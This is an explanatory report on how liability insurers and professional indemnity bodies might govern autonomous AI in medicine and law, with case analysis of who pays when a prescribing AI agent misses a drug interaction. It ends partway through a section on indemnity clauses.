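# Professional indemnity and liability insurance as regulators of autonomous AI

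## What is professional indemnity, and why might insurers govern behaviour?

Professional indemnity insurance covers claims that a professional's service or advice was negligent. Doctors usually call it malpractice insurance, and American businesses buy it as errors and omissions (E and O) cover. In many places a doctor or law firm may not practise without it or something close to it, so the companies and associations that supply it have some say in who practises and how. These suppliers now have to decide whether and how to cover AI systems that diagnose, prescribe or give legal help, some of which act before any person has checked their work. If insurers refuse to cover such a system, it may never reach a patient or client, even if public regulators approve of it. Insurers may also set conditions for cover, which may work much like safety rules.

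### What the insurer promises

Suppose a surgeon pays a yearly premium for a policy with a limit of £1 million and a deductible (which British insurers call an excess) of £10,000. A patient sues, and the case settles for £300,000. The surgeon pays the first £10,000. The insurer pays the other £290,000 in damages and the defence costs, which are mostly lawyers' fees. If the patient had won £1.4 million, the insurer would have paid damages only up to the limit, and the surgeon would have owed the rest.

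In practice, patients seldom collect damages above the policy limit. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, a review of how American liability insurers influence the people they insure, found strong evidence that the limit caps what an individual doctor pays. They add that some doctors, perhaps for this reason, buy less cover than a serious claim would need. They also note that malpractice insurers typically control the defence and settlement, though some policies still let the doctor veto a settlement. The insurer therefore often decides whether to defend a doctor's conduct or concede that it was poor.

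Most professional policies are claims-made, which means that the insurer providing cover when the claim arrives pays, even if a different insurer provided cover when the mistake happened. Under occurrence cover, the insurer at the time of the mistake pays, so a doctor who errs in 2026 can turn to the 2026 insurer even if the patient sues in 2031. Gaps of that length are common. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, treats the delay as a reason for insurers to find out now what their clients do with AI. Claims-made terms also let the insurer decide again each year whether to cover old work. Unless a regulator forbids it, an insurer can add an exclusion at renewal that drops cover for past mistakes nobody has yet complained about.

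Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, from other companies. The reinsurer takes a share of the insurer's losses in return for a share of the premium, which lets the insurer accept risks too large for its own capital. A reinsurer that refuses to cover a kind of loss can therefore make insurance against it scarce, even though it doesn't deal with the doctors or lawyers who buy that insurance.

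### Who provides the cover

A commercial insurer sells a contract that requires it to pay claims that fall within the wording, and the policyholder can sue if it does not. A mutual insurer sells the same sort of contract but belongs to its policyholders. Ownership may affect how hard an insurer pushes the people it covers. Baker and Swedloff speculate that American malpractice insurers long put their political effort into limiting lawsuits, and little into patient safety, because they identified closely with the medical profession and thought doctors would rather buy from an insurer that defended their autonomy.

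Under discretionary indemnity, a mutual defence body may help a member with a claim, but no insurance contract binds it to do so. Three such bodies serve British doctors: the Medical Defence Union (MDU), the Medical Protection Society, and the Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland (MDDUS). Canada has the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA). The CMPA's *How we protect you* describes assistance that has no financial limit and depends on whether the doctor was a member when the care took place. MDDUS has argued that discretion lets it help members more flexibly than an insurer could.

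Discretion also allows a defence body to refuse help. The Medical Defence Union (MDU) was helping a surgeon named Hussain against a negligence claim but withdrew its help in December 2017, partway through the case, according to a judgment published by the National Archives. When he asked it to reconsider, it upheld its decision and wrote to him about how its subscriptions depend on a member's income. The neurosurgeon in *Christos Tolias v The Medical Defence Union* (2025) had been a member when he operated on the patient who later sued. The MDU twice refused to assist him, and the High Court backed the MDU, as Romero reports in *Medical Defence Union defeats neurosurgeon in court over denied indemnity*.

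The British government has worried about discretionary indemnity for years. *Appropriate clinical negligence cover* (2022), its summary of consultation responses, notes that defence bodies have no contractual duty to pay a claim and no legal duty to hold enough reserves, and that the financial regulators do not supervise the indemnity they provide. Ministers had preferred to make every professional outside a state scheme hold supervised cover, but in January 2025 the defence bodies launched their own code of practice. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025) presents the code as a way to make discretionary indemnity more transparent.

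State schemes are the remaining kind of provider. Hospital doctors in England's National Health Service (NHS) get their indemnity through their employer's membership of a public scheme, and since April 2019 another scheme has covered NHS work in general practice. The government created the general practice scheme because the cost of indemnity was driving doctors away and because it feared that a defence body might decline to pay. No insurer assesses individual NHS hospital doctors, so their scheme can put pressure on them only through their employer. The schemes pay only for negligence claims. Doctors who want help with a disciplinary case, or who also see private patients, still need a defence body or an insurer.

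### Cover as permission to practise

Section 44C of the UK's Medical Act 1983 requires practising doctors to have cover appropriate to "the nature and extent of the risks" of their work. The cover can be an insurance policy, another arrangement to indemnify the doctor, or a combination of the two. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, can refuse a licence to an applicant who cannot show that cover will be in place, and can withdraw one from a doctor who lacks it. The GMC's *Insurance, indemnity and medico-legal support for doctors* describes the question of how much cover is enough as complex and refers doctors to the defence bodies and insurers for advice, so the suppliers of cover help determine what the legal duty requires.

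For law firms in England and Wales, the mechanism is more explicit. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires each firm it authorises to hold a policy on its minimum terms, covering at least £3 million for any one claim if the firm is, broadly, a limited liability business and £2 million otherwise. The policy must also cover defence costs on top of these amounts, without a cap. Any insurer authorised in the UK may join the scheme by signing an annual agreement, but it does not have to offer terms to every firm, as the SRA (2014) explained in an application to its oversight body. A firm that fails to renew gets 90 more days of cover from its last insurer. After the first 30 days it may not take on new business, and the SRA tells it in *Professional indemnity insurance* (2019) to plan an orderly closure in case it cannot find a policy.

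In the first year of the 90-day arrangement, 277 firms missed the deadline, and 141 still had no insurer when the regulator wrote to warn them, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Solicitors Regulation Authority warning over PI cover*. Those 141 firms had to find an insurer or close.

American lawyers face less legal compulsion. When Baker and Swedloff wrote, only Oregon made every practising lawyer carry insurance, and it required them to buy the basic layer from a state fund. But pressure to insure doesn't come only from the law. Business customers turn away suppliers who cannot show a certificate of insurance, and private hospitals in Britain often ask a doctor for proof of indemnity before hiring. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, calls insurers gatekeepers because it is hard, if not impossible, to work in law, medicine or engineering without liability cover.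 *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an uninsurable activity is in effect prohibited. One of its examples is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Most large oil terminals would not let an uninsured tanker dock, and Iran's exports collapsed. The "perhaps most" is a judgement, though, not a measurement. Plenty of firms run some risks uninsured, and the claim is safest where a rule or a contract makes cover compulsory.

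### The insurer's means of control

An insurer that has agreed to pay for negligence has a reason to want less of it. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can sometimes set safety standards better than government can, because they already collect the relevant information to run their business. Insurers have six main ways to act on that information.

- Refusing cover. Where cover is compulsory, a refusal by every provider ends a practice. Insurance prices for English solicitors were soft in 2026, yet a broker told the Law Gazette that firms which look like poor risks do not necessarily find cover easier to get. Defence bodies can shut people out as well: the judgment in *Johnson v Medical Defence Union Ltd* describes articles that purport to give the MDU's board absolute discretion to end a membership.
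- Excluding activities. The professional keeps the policy but carries one kind of loss alone. American malpractice policies commonly exclude criminal acts and sexual misconduct. An insurer can add an exclusion to a standard policy by endorsement, which means an extra clause.
- Setting conditions. Cyber insurers ask applicants long questionnaires about their security and want certain safeguards in place. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to treat AI the same way and to make sound risk management a prerequisite for full cover.
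- Pricing. A higher premium for riskier work discourages it. The signal can be blunt: Baker and Swedloff report that malpractice insurers generally price an individual doctor's cover by specialty and location, so a careful surgeon pays the same as a careless one next door. Such pricing may still put a doctor off delivering babies only now and then.
- Inspecting. An insurer can visit, audit or monitor, and then recommend changes. Logue finds that insurers do surprisingly little of this. One possible reason is that most American states allow an injured person to sue an insurer that inspected negligently, while an insurer that never inspected runs no such risk.
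- Contesting claims. An insurer can refuse to pay when the policyholder has broken the terms. The threat works in advance, if the policyholder knows the terms and believes the insurer will enforce them.

Insurers also give safety advice, pay for research and lobby for laws. None of this guarantees safer practice, because being insured weakens the incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term net regulatory effect for the overall reduction in harm when an insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the answer, but the definition is useful to either side of the argument.

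### How this differs from public regulation

The GMC's power over a doctor's licence comes from an Act of Parliament, and the Privy Council must approve its regulations on what doctors must disclose about their cover. An insurer's power comes from contract and from its freedom to decline one. The CMPA emphasises this distinction, saying that it does not regulate medicine, set standards of care, or grant or remove licences. That is correct as a statement about authority, but it leaves out the influence a body can have over its members because it may decide not to help them.

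Insurers also differ from regulators in their accountability. They answer to shareholders or members and have no duty to weigh the benefit to patients of a service they would rather not cover. CSIS observes that American state insurance regulators oversee solvency and consumer protection but do not generally direct which risks insurers accept. A doctor who loses a licence can appeal, but one whom an insurer turns down can usually only try another insurer. Existing policyholders can sue on the contract. Members of a discretionary body have much weaker grounds to sue, as several respondents to the British government's consultation complained.

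A public regulator can also take some of these powers away from insurers. The clearest case is the SRA's minimum terms, which let an insurer exclude only what is on a closed list that does not include AI. The insurer cannot refuse a client's claim because the firm misled the insurer or broke a condition, even fraudulently, although it may later recover money from the people responsible. So an insurer that dislikes how an English law firm uses AI can charge more or decline to renew, but it cannot exclude AI from the compulsory layer of cover.

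### AI that advises and AI that acts

Liability and insurance cover both depend heavily on whether a person approves a step before it takes effect. Suppose a program reads a patient's record and suggests renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets, and a doctor looks at the suggestion and signs. If the renewal was a mistake, the patient can say that the doctor should have caught it, and the doctor's indemnity provider faces a familiar sort of claim. Now suppose the program sends the renewal to the pharmacy itself. It is then an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that takes a consequential step without a person's prior approval. No clinician judged this patient's case, so the patient has to claim against whoever built, offered or was supposed to oversee the system, and a policy for a clinician's own services may not cover the claim.

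Whether software is an adviser or an agent depends on whether a person must approve its decisions before they take effect, not on how capable the software is. A hospital can turn an adviser into an agent by removing one approval screen. Checking a sample of decisions a week later does not make it an adviser again, because patients have already received their tablets. Some cases fall in between. For example, a lawyer who approves two hundred letters with a single click has formally approved each one but may have read none of them.

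Autonomy also weakens the power that compulsory cover gives insurers. The Medical Act requires cover of people who hold a licence to practise, and the SRA's rules require it of the firms it has authorised. Software holds no licence, and the company that sells it may not be a law firm or employ any doctors. If a solicitors' firm runs an agent as part of its own practice, its compulsory policy still covers its liability to clients. But if a technology company offers the agent directly to the public, neither rule requires the company to buy cover, and an insurer can stop it only if someone else, such as a hospital, a business customer or the authority that licenses the service, insists on seeing a policy.

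## Who is liable when an AI agent conducts a consultation?

American and English courts have no special rule for an AI agent that injures a patient, so the patient has to sue under rules made for careless people and faulty goods. The company that offers the agent is most likely to pay, but a claim against it could rest on several grounds, each of which may involve a different insurance policy.

### A missed drug interaction

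Suppose Anna takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and needs more tablets. She goes to a telehealth company whose AI agent works much like the Utah service that the law firm Dinsmore describes in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The agent confirms her identity and location, asks about her symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and checks for drug interactions. If it finds a problem, it passes the case to a clinician. Otherwise it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy.

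Anna tells the agent that another clinic, which didn't know about the lisinopril, has just started her on a water tablet called spironolactone. Both drugs can raise blood potassium. Doctors sometimes prescribe them together, but check the patient's potassium within a week or two. The agent misses the interaction and renews the lisinopril for 90 days, and nobody orders a blood test. Three weeks later Anna's heart stops. Paramedics revive her, but she has brain damage.

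A developer built the agent, and the telehealth company deployed it under its own brand. A doctor employed by the company is named on the prescription as the prescriber but never saw the case. Anna may have a claim against any of them, and perhaps against the clinic and the pharmacist too. She cannot sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing.

### Vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer

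If one of the company's doctors had made the same mistake, Anna could have relied on vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong. The company would have had to pay even if it had hired and supervised the doctor perfectly. A court would assess the claim in three steps.

1. A wrongdoer. Somebody must have committed a wrong against Anna. For negligence, this means that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and caused her injury by doing so.
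2. A relationship. The doctor must be the company's employee or hold a position much like an employee's. American courts look mainly at whether the company has the right to control how the doctor works. The UK Supreme Court, in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), asked whether the relationship was employment or akin to it. Contractors who run their own businesses usually fall outside.
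3. A wrong within the scope of that relationship. In *BXB* the court looked for a close connection between the wrong and the acts that the employer had authorised. The company hired the doctor to renew prescriptions, so a bad renewal easily qualifies.

If the agent takes the doctor's place, it passes the scope test, because the company put it there to renew prescriptions. It might also pass the relationship test, because the company controls it more closely than any employee. But only a person or an organisation can owe Anna a duty of care. The agent can make a mistake but cannot be negligent, so there is no negligence by the agent for the company to be vicariously liable for. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University describes the same difficulty, that courts can hold people and companies,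 but not products, to standards of behaviour.

A judge could avoid this problem by treating the agent as an employee by analogy. The court would ask whether a human doctor who did what the agent did would have been negligent. If so, the company would have to pay as though it had employed that doctor. The usual reasons for vicarious liability all apply. The company profits from the renewals, decides how they happen, and can insure against mistakes more cheaply than Anna can. It would also be odd if a company could escape liability for a mistake by replacing a human doctor with an agent.

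The objection is that the judge would have to invent a wrongdoer. That would be a large step, especially for English judges, because the Supreme Court has restricted vicarious liability in recent years, and the claimant in *BXB* lost. A legislature could take the same step more easily.

### What agency law adds

Lawyers use the word "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of another. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

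This helps Anna because, if the agent is the company's instrument, then the company renewed her prescription and cannot blame the software. But she still has to show that the company was negligent, which agency law does not settle.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, is the best-known chatbot case and shows how these two questions differ. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount, but did not get it.

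Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

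Rivers applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, so he did not need vicarious liability. Under that law, the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care to give him accurate information. Rivers's reasoning is weakest on how to tell whether a company took reasonable care, which is the question that matters most to Anna. Air Canada did not tell Rivers what kind of chatbot it used. He found a lack of care because the chatbot was wrong and the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He did not consider how much testing a reasonable airline would have done. If other judges reasoned this way, negligence law would make a company liable for nearly every error its agent made.

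Courts may not follow the Air Canada decision. It came from a small-claims tribunal, which does not bind any court, and an employee represented the airline. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as a small step beyond earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. The law academic Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Both descriptions seem fair. The case was also easier than Anna's in one respect, because the airline had a written policy that showed the chatbot to be wrong, whereas no page on the telehealth company's website sets out whether Anna should have had more lisinopril.

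Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. A better-prepared company might produce its terms, but in England they would not help it against Anna, because a business cannot exclude liability for personal injury caused by its negligence.

### Can the developer be the company's agent?

A company that sells software can be a legal agent, although the software itself cannot, according to *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a decision by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it was a software vendor and did not employ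 any of the people who had turned him down.

American laws against job discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Lin held that Workday could be such an agent, because its customers had allegedly handed its software the job of rejecting candidates. In her view, it made no difference whether a person or a program did that job. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthday and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision.

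She also wanted to close a gap in liability. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that, without their knowledge, screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew what the tool did. Unless the vendor counted as their agent, it seemed nobody would be liable.

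Lin's contrast applies quite well to medicine. A drug database that a doctor consults is like the spreadsheet. Anna's agent makes the prescribing decision itself, so its developer has arguably taken over part of a clinician's job and should owe the duties that go with it.

But the decision is of limited help to Anna. The agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company, so the case does not make software a wrongdoer. Lin was applying statutes that mention agents, and the law of negligence has no such clause. She let through the claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, and a claimant can win those without proving that anybody was careless or meant to discriminate. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts from which a court could infer that Workday intended it. So she never had to decide what would make an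 automated decision negligent. She was also ruling on a motion to dismiss, at which a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Workday could still disprove them.

### Duties that a company cannot hand over

English courts sometimes hold that a defendant owed a duty it could not delegate to anyone else. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a girl suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the school could not delegate its duty to take care of her during lessons, so the council could be liable for the contractor's negligence. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed such a duty to a patient treated by its self-employed dentists, even though they were too independent for him to be vicariously liable for them.

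Anna fits most of the conditions in *Woodland*. She was a patient and depended on the company, it had accepted her into its care, she had no control over how it did the work, and the mistake occurred in the task it had taken on. The last condition is a problem because it also requires the party to whom the defendant delegated the task to have been negligent, and the agent cannot be negligent.

A judge could answer that the company never delegated anything. It promised Anna a competent review of her prescription, used a tool to do it, and failed to provide one. This seems a more natural extension of the law than imagining an employee, because the court would hold the company to its own duty without inventing a wrong by someone else. The court would still need a way to decide what a competent review is.

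American states differ on when a hospital's duties are non-delegable. Many reach a similar result through apparent agency, which makes a hospital liable for an independent doctor who the patient reasonably believed was part of the hospital. That doctrine also assumes that a human doctor was negligent.

### The company's own negligence

Anna's most conventional claim is that the company itself was careless in how it chose, set up or supervised the agent. This claim doesn't depend on the agent's legal status. American hospitals have faced such claims at least since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois case, and English hospitals owe patients a duty to run a reasonably safe system. Anna's lawyers would want to know whether the company tested the agent on patients who take interacting drugs, kept the agent's drug information up to date, and sent patients with a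 new medicine to a clinician. They would also want to know what it did about earlier mistakes. Insurers can do most about this claim because they can ask the same questions before offering a policy.

Anna has a strong claim if the company was careless, but she may get nothing if it was careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors make a dangerous mistake in 5 of every 10,000 renewals and the agent makes one in 2 of every 10,000. The company has good evidence for both rates and checks a sample of the agent's decisions every week. Over a million renewals, switching from doctors to the agent cuts dangerous mistakes from 500 to 200. But a patient injured by a doctor can usually sue over how the doctor handled her own case, and the doctor's low average error rate is no defence. A patient injured by the agent has to show that the company was careless to use the agent at all, or careless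 in how it ran the agent, and the company's evidence suggests that it was not. Fewer patients are injured, but almost none of them has a good claim in negligence.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the standard of care. A court could choose among at least three.

- The reasonable doctor. The court looks at Anna's answers and asks what a competent doctor would have done with them. English law offers some support for this. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), the Court of Appeal tied the standard to the post a doctor fills, so that inexperience was no excuse. A company that puts software in a doctor's post could hardly ask for a lower standard.
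- The reasonable agent. The court compares the agent with other systems available at the time. This standard rises as the technology improves, and it may end up above what anyone expects of a doctor. It also requires somebody to test rival systems on the same case, ideally in the versions that were on sale when Anna had her consultation.
- The reasonable operator. The court looks only at how the company tested and monitored the agent, and accepts that a well-run system will sometimes injure people.

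The reasonable doctor standard has a practical advantage, because courts know how to apply it. Under the English rule from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they acted as a responsible body of medical opinion would accept, provided that opinion withstands logical analysis. American courts likewise rely on expert witnesses from the defendant's field. An expert can explain what a doctor should do when a patient on lisinopril reports starting spironolactone. By contrast, there is no profession of AI agents whose members could testify about accepted practice.

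Malpractice insurers could also price this standard most easily, because they have decades of claims that courts judged in this way. But a court that applied it would hold a careful company liable for mistakes the company could not reasonably have prevented. That is effectively strict liability, and some judges will want a statute before they impose it.

### The doctor named on the prescription

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any harm that follows, as Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) explains. Anna's named doctor could reply that he never saw her case, so he never exercised any judgement about it. This defence might succeed in the United States, because a malpractice claim there generally requires a relationship between doctor and patient. An English court would probably ask whether he had assumed responsibility for her treatment.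 Allowing the company to use his licence so that pharmacists would dispense the tablets looks a lot like doing so.

Anna could argue, without having to show that he missed the interaction, that no competent doctor would put his name to thousands of prescriptions without finding out how the agent checks for interactions, or looking at some of its work. If a court agreed, it would have found a human wrongdoer, and the company would be vicariously liable for his negligence because it employs him. By naming a doctor, the company has closed the gap in Anna's claim against it. It has also exposed the doctor's malpractice insurer to mistakes in consultations that no doctor conducted, which gives the insurer a strong reason to ask doctors about such arrangements or forbid them.

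American hospitals face a similar problem. According to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, healthcare providers in most states remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He thinks responsibility becomes less clear as agents act more independently, and describes a standoff between hospitals and the leading AI laboratories over who will bear it. Much of that dispute concerns indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses from claims.

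Courts have said little about who is liable when an AI agent conducts a consultation. The health law professor Michelle Mello of Stanford told Marketplace in June 2026 that it was unclear whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She said courts had not settled the question, mostly because nobody had yet brought it to them, and she saw little evidence that such claims were coming. Five months later, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) covered the argument over who should pay and described only one lawsuit, about a heart screening tool in Alabama. The lack of rulings is weak evidence about how safe these services are, because they are new and mostly handle low-risk medicines, and malpractice claims often take years to reach a judgment.

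### Product liability in the European Union

Anna may do better against the developer if she can argue that the agent was a defective product. Product liability is usually strict, so she would have to show that the product was defective and injured her, but not that anyone was careless. She would therefore not need to establish who counts as the wrongdoer.

The most ambitious version is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The German draft law also covers cloud-based software, according to slides from the medical technology association BVMed (2026), so it should not matter that Anna's agent runs on a server. If she lived in the EU, the directive would help her in several ways.

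- She would have more defendants. A company that puts its own brand on a product and presents itself as the maker counts as a manufacturer, so the telehealth company could be liable alongside the developer. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative.
- The developer could not shelter behind other people's mistakes. Its liability to Anna does not shrink because the pharmacist or the named doctor also failed to act. It may shrink if Anna was at fault herself, for example by not mentioning the spironolactone.
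- The developer could not avoid liability through its terms of use, because no contract can limit what it owes an injured person under the directive.
- Updates would not get the developer off the hook. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was under its control.

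One of the developer's remaining defences is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. This would be unlikely to work for a drug interaction described in standard pharmacology textbooks.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. If an AI legal adviser missed a filing deadline and its client lost a claim worth €50,000, the client would have to rely on contract or negligence.

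Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, with less than four months to go, three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress, among them Spain and Portugal. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

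The delay affects patients because an individual generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. If Anna lived in Vienna and the agent injured her before Austria passed its law, she would have to sue under the old Austrian rules, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as their wording allowed.

### Product liability in England and the United States

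England still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which also imposes strict liability for defective products. The Law Commission's *Product liability* notes concerns that the Act's focus on tangible products is out of date. Anna's agent reached her through a website, so her lawyers would struggle to show that it was a product. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, provisionally proposed in October 2026 to include software and AI systems however the supplier delivers them. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and legislation would come later. *Transposition Time*, by the law firm CMS, points out that Northern Ireland, unlike England, has to implement the EU directive by the same date as the member states. A patient in Belfast may therefore have a strict liability claim that a patient in London lacks.

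Until Parliament changes the law, English patients will mostly have to sue whoever deployed the agent. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to find and prevent the risks.

American product liability is mostly state law, and the states disagree. Duffourc mentions an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, over a teenager's suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Anna could say that a failure to check interactions is a design fault. The developer would reply that she is complaining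 about one piece of bad medical advice.

The learned intermediary doctrine also limits product claims in medicine. Under it, a manufacturer of prescription drugs or devices can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. Similarly, in the Alabama case that Bettelheim describes, a patient died but the developer of the heart screening software was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This defence is strong for software that advises a doctor, but it should be weak for Anna's developer, since its agent is meant to decide without a doctor and no intermediary read the warning. Greater autonomy therefore shifts liability towards the developer, which gives developers a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge.

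### Proving defect and causation

Even a patient with a clear right to sue under product liability has to prove that the agent was defective. The directive and the English Act use similar tests, based on the safety that people are entitled to expect. It is unclear how these tests apply to a product that works well on average. If the agent makes fewer dangerous mistakes than doctors, the developer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect better.

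English judges have disagreed about this kind of problem. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective, even though no test could have found the infection at the time, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the same court was readier to weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and held that a hip implant that had broken was not defective. On the first approach, Anna's renewal is like the infected blood, and the agent's good average is no defence, though it could be a complete defence on the second. In many American states, the test is instead whether the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design, so Anna would need an expert to show that some affordable change, such as a fixed list of dangerous drug pairs, would have caught the problem. She might well succeed,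 because the interaction is so well known.

AI also makes the evidence harder to get. The developer may have replaced the model by the time Anna sues. Even the same model might answer the same questions differently, so rerunning the consultation would prove little. She needs the records of her consultation, the version of the model and the developer's test results, all of which the defendants hold. The Law Commission notes that claimants under the 1987 Act may already face significant difficulties proving defect and causation in technical cases.

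Under the directive, once Anna has put forward enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has. The court must presume that the agent was defective if the developer doesn't comply, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If proving a defect or its link to her injury is still excessively difficult for technical reasons after disclosure, she need only show that the defect or link is likely, and the court must presume it. The developer can rebut each presumption with its own evidence. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumptions easier to use there. The Law Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for England, in cases with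 exceptional problems of evidence.

Whichever claim Anna brings, she also has to prove causation, which means showing that her heart would probably not have stopped if the agent had done its job. She would need evidence that a clinician who received a warning would have ordered a blood test, that the test would have shown rising potassium, and that a change of tablets would have come in time. The defendants will challenge whichever of these points is weakest. If her potassium rose suddenly in the third week, for example, an earlier test might have been normal, and she could lose against all of them.

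The clinic that prescribed the spironolactone and the pharmacist who dispensed the tablets may also be at fault. In England, Anna could usually recover all her damages from any defendant whose fault contributed to a single injury. If the total were £2 million and the developer had no money, the telehealth company or its insurer might have to pay all of it and then try to recover a share from the others. Many American states have restricted this rule, so a defendant may owe only its own share, and the patient bears the loss if another defendant cannot pay.

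Anna's lawyers would probably bring every claim they could at once. If the doctor was negligent, the claim would go to his malpractice insurer. If the company was careless, it would go to the company's own professional insurer, and if the agent was defective, to the insurer that wrote the developer's product liability or technology E and O policy. Each insurer would have a reason to argue that another policy covers the loss, and Anna might wait years while they argued.

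## How do contracts shift liability between developers, hospitals and clinicians?

Anna can choose whom to sue, but not who finally pays. The developer, the telehealth company and its doctors may have agreed before her injury how to divide the cost of claims. Their agreement doesn't bind Anna, because she never signed it, but it matters when whoever paid her tries to recover the money from someone else.

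In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) Ltd* (1987), the English Court of Appeal enforced such an agreement against a customer that had hired an excavator and its driver from Lohan. The driver's negligence killed a man named Thompson, and his widow won damages from Lohan, the driver's employer. Lohan then claimed the money back from the customer, which had accepted responsibility for the driver in the hire contract. The English ban on excluding liability for negligent injury did not apply, because the clause did not reduce the widow's compensation. A hospital that rents an AI agent could likewise have to reimburse the supplier if it accepted a similar clause. American courts also generally enforce these clauses between businesses, though many require very clear wording before they make one side pay for the other's negligence.

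Contracts matter more while the law is unsettled. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it is unclear in the United States who must validate medical AI models and who must pay when things go wrong. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics (2025), vendor contracts can shift liability long before a case reaches court.

### Indemnities and caps

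An indemnity clause covers only the claims it describes. A developer may agree to pay if somebody sues the hospital for copyright infringement, but not if a patient sues over an injury. Or the developer may cover injuries only if the hospital can prove that the developer was negligent, which leaves the hospital with much the same problems of proof as Anna. Hospitals would prefer a clause that covers any claim arising from a software error and requires the developer to pay for the defence.

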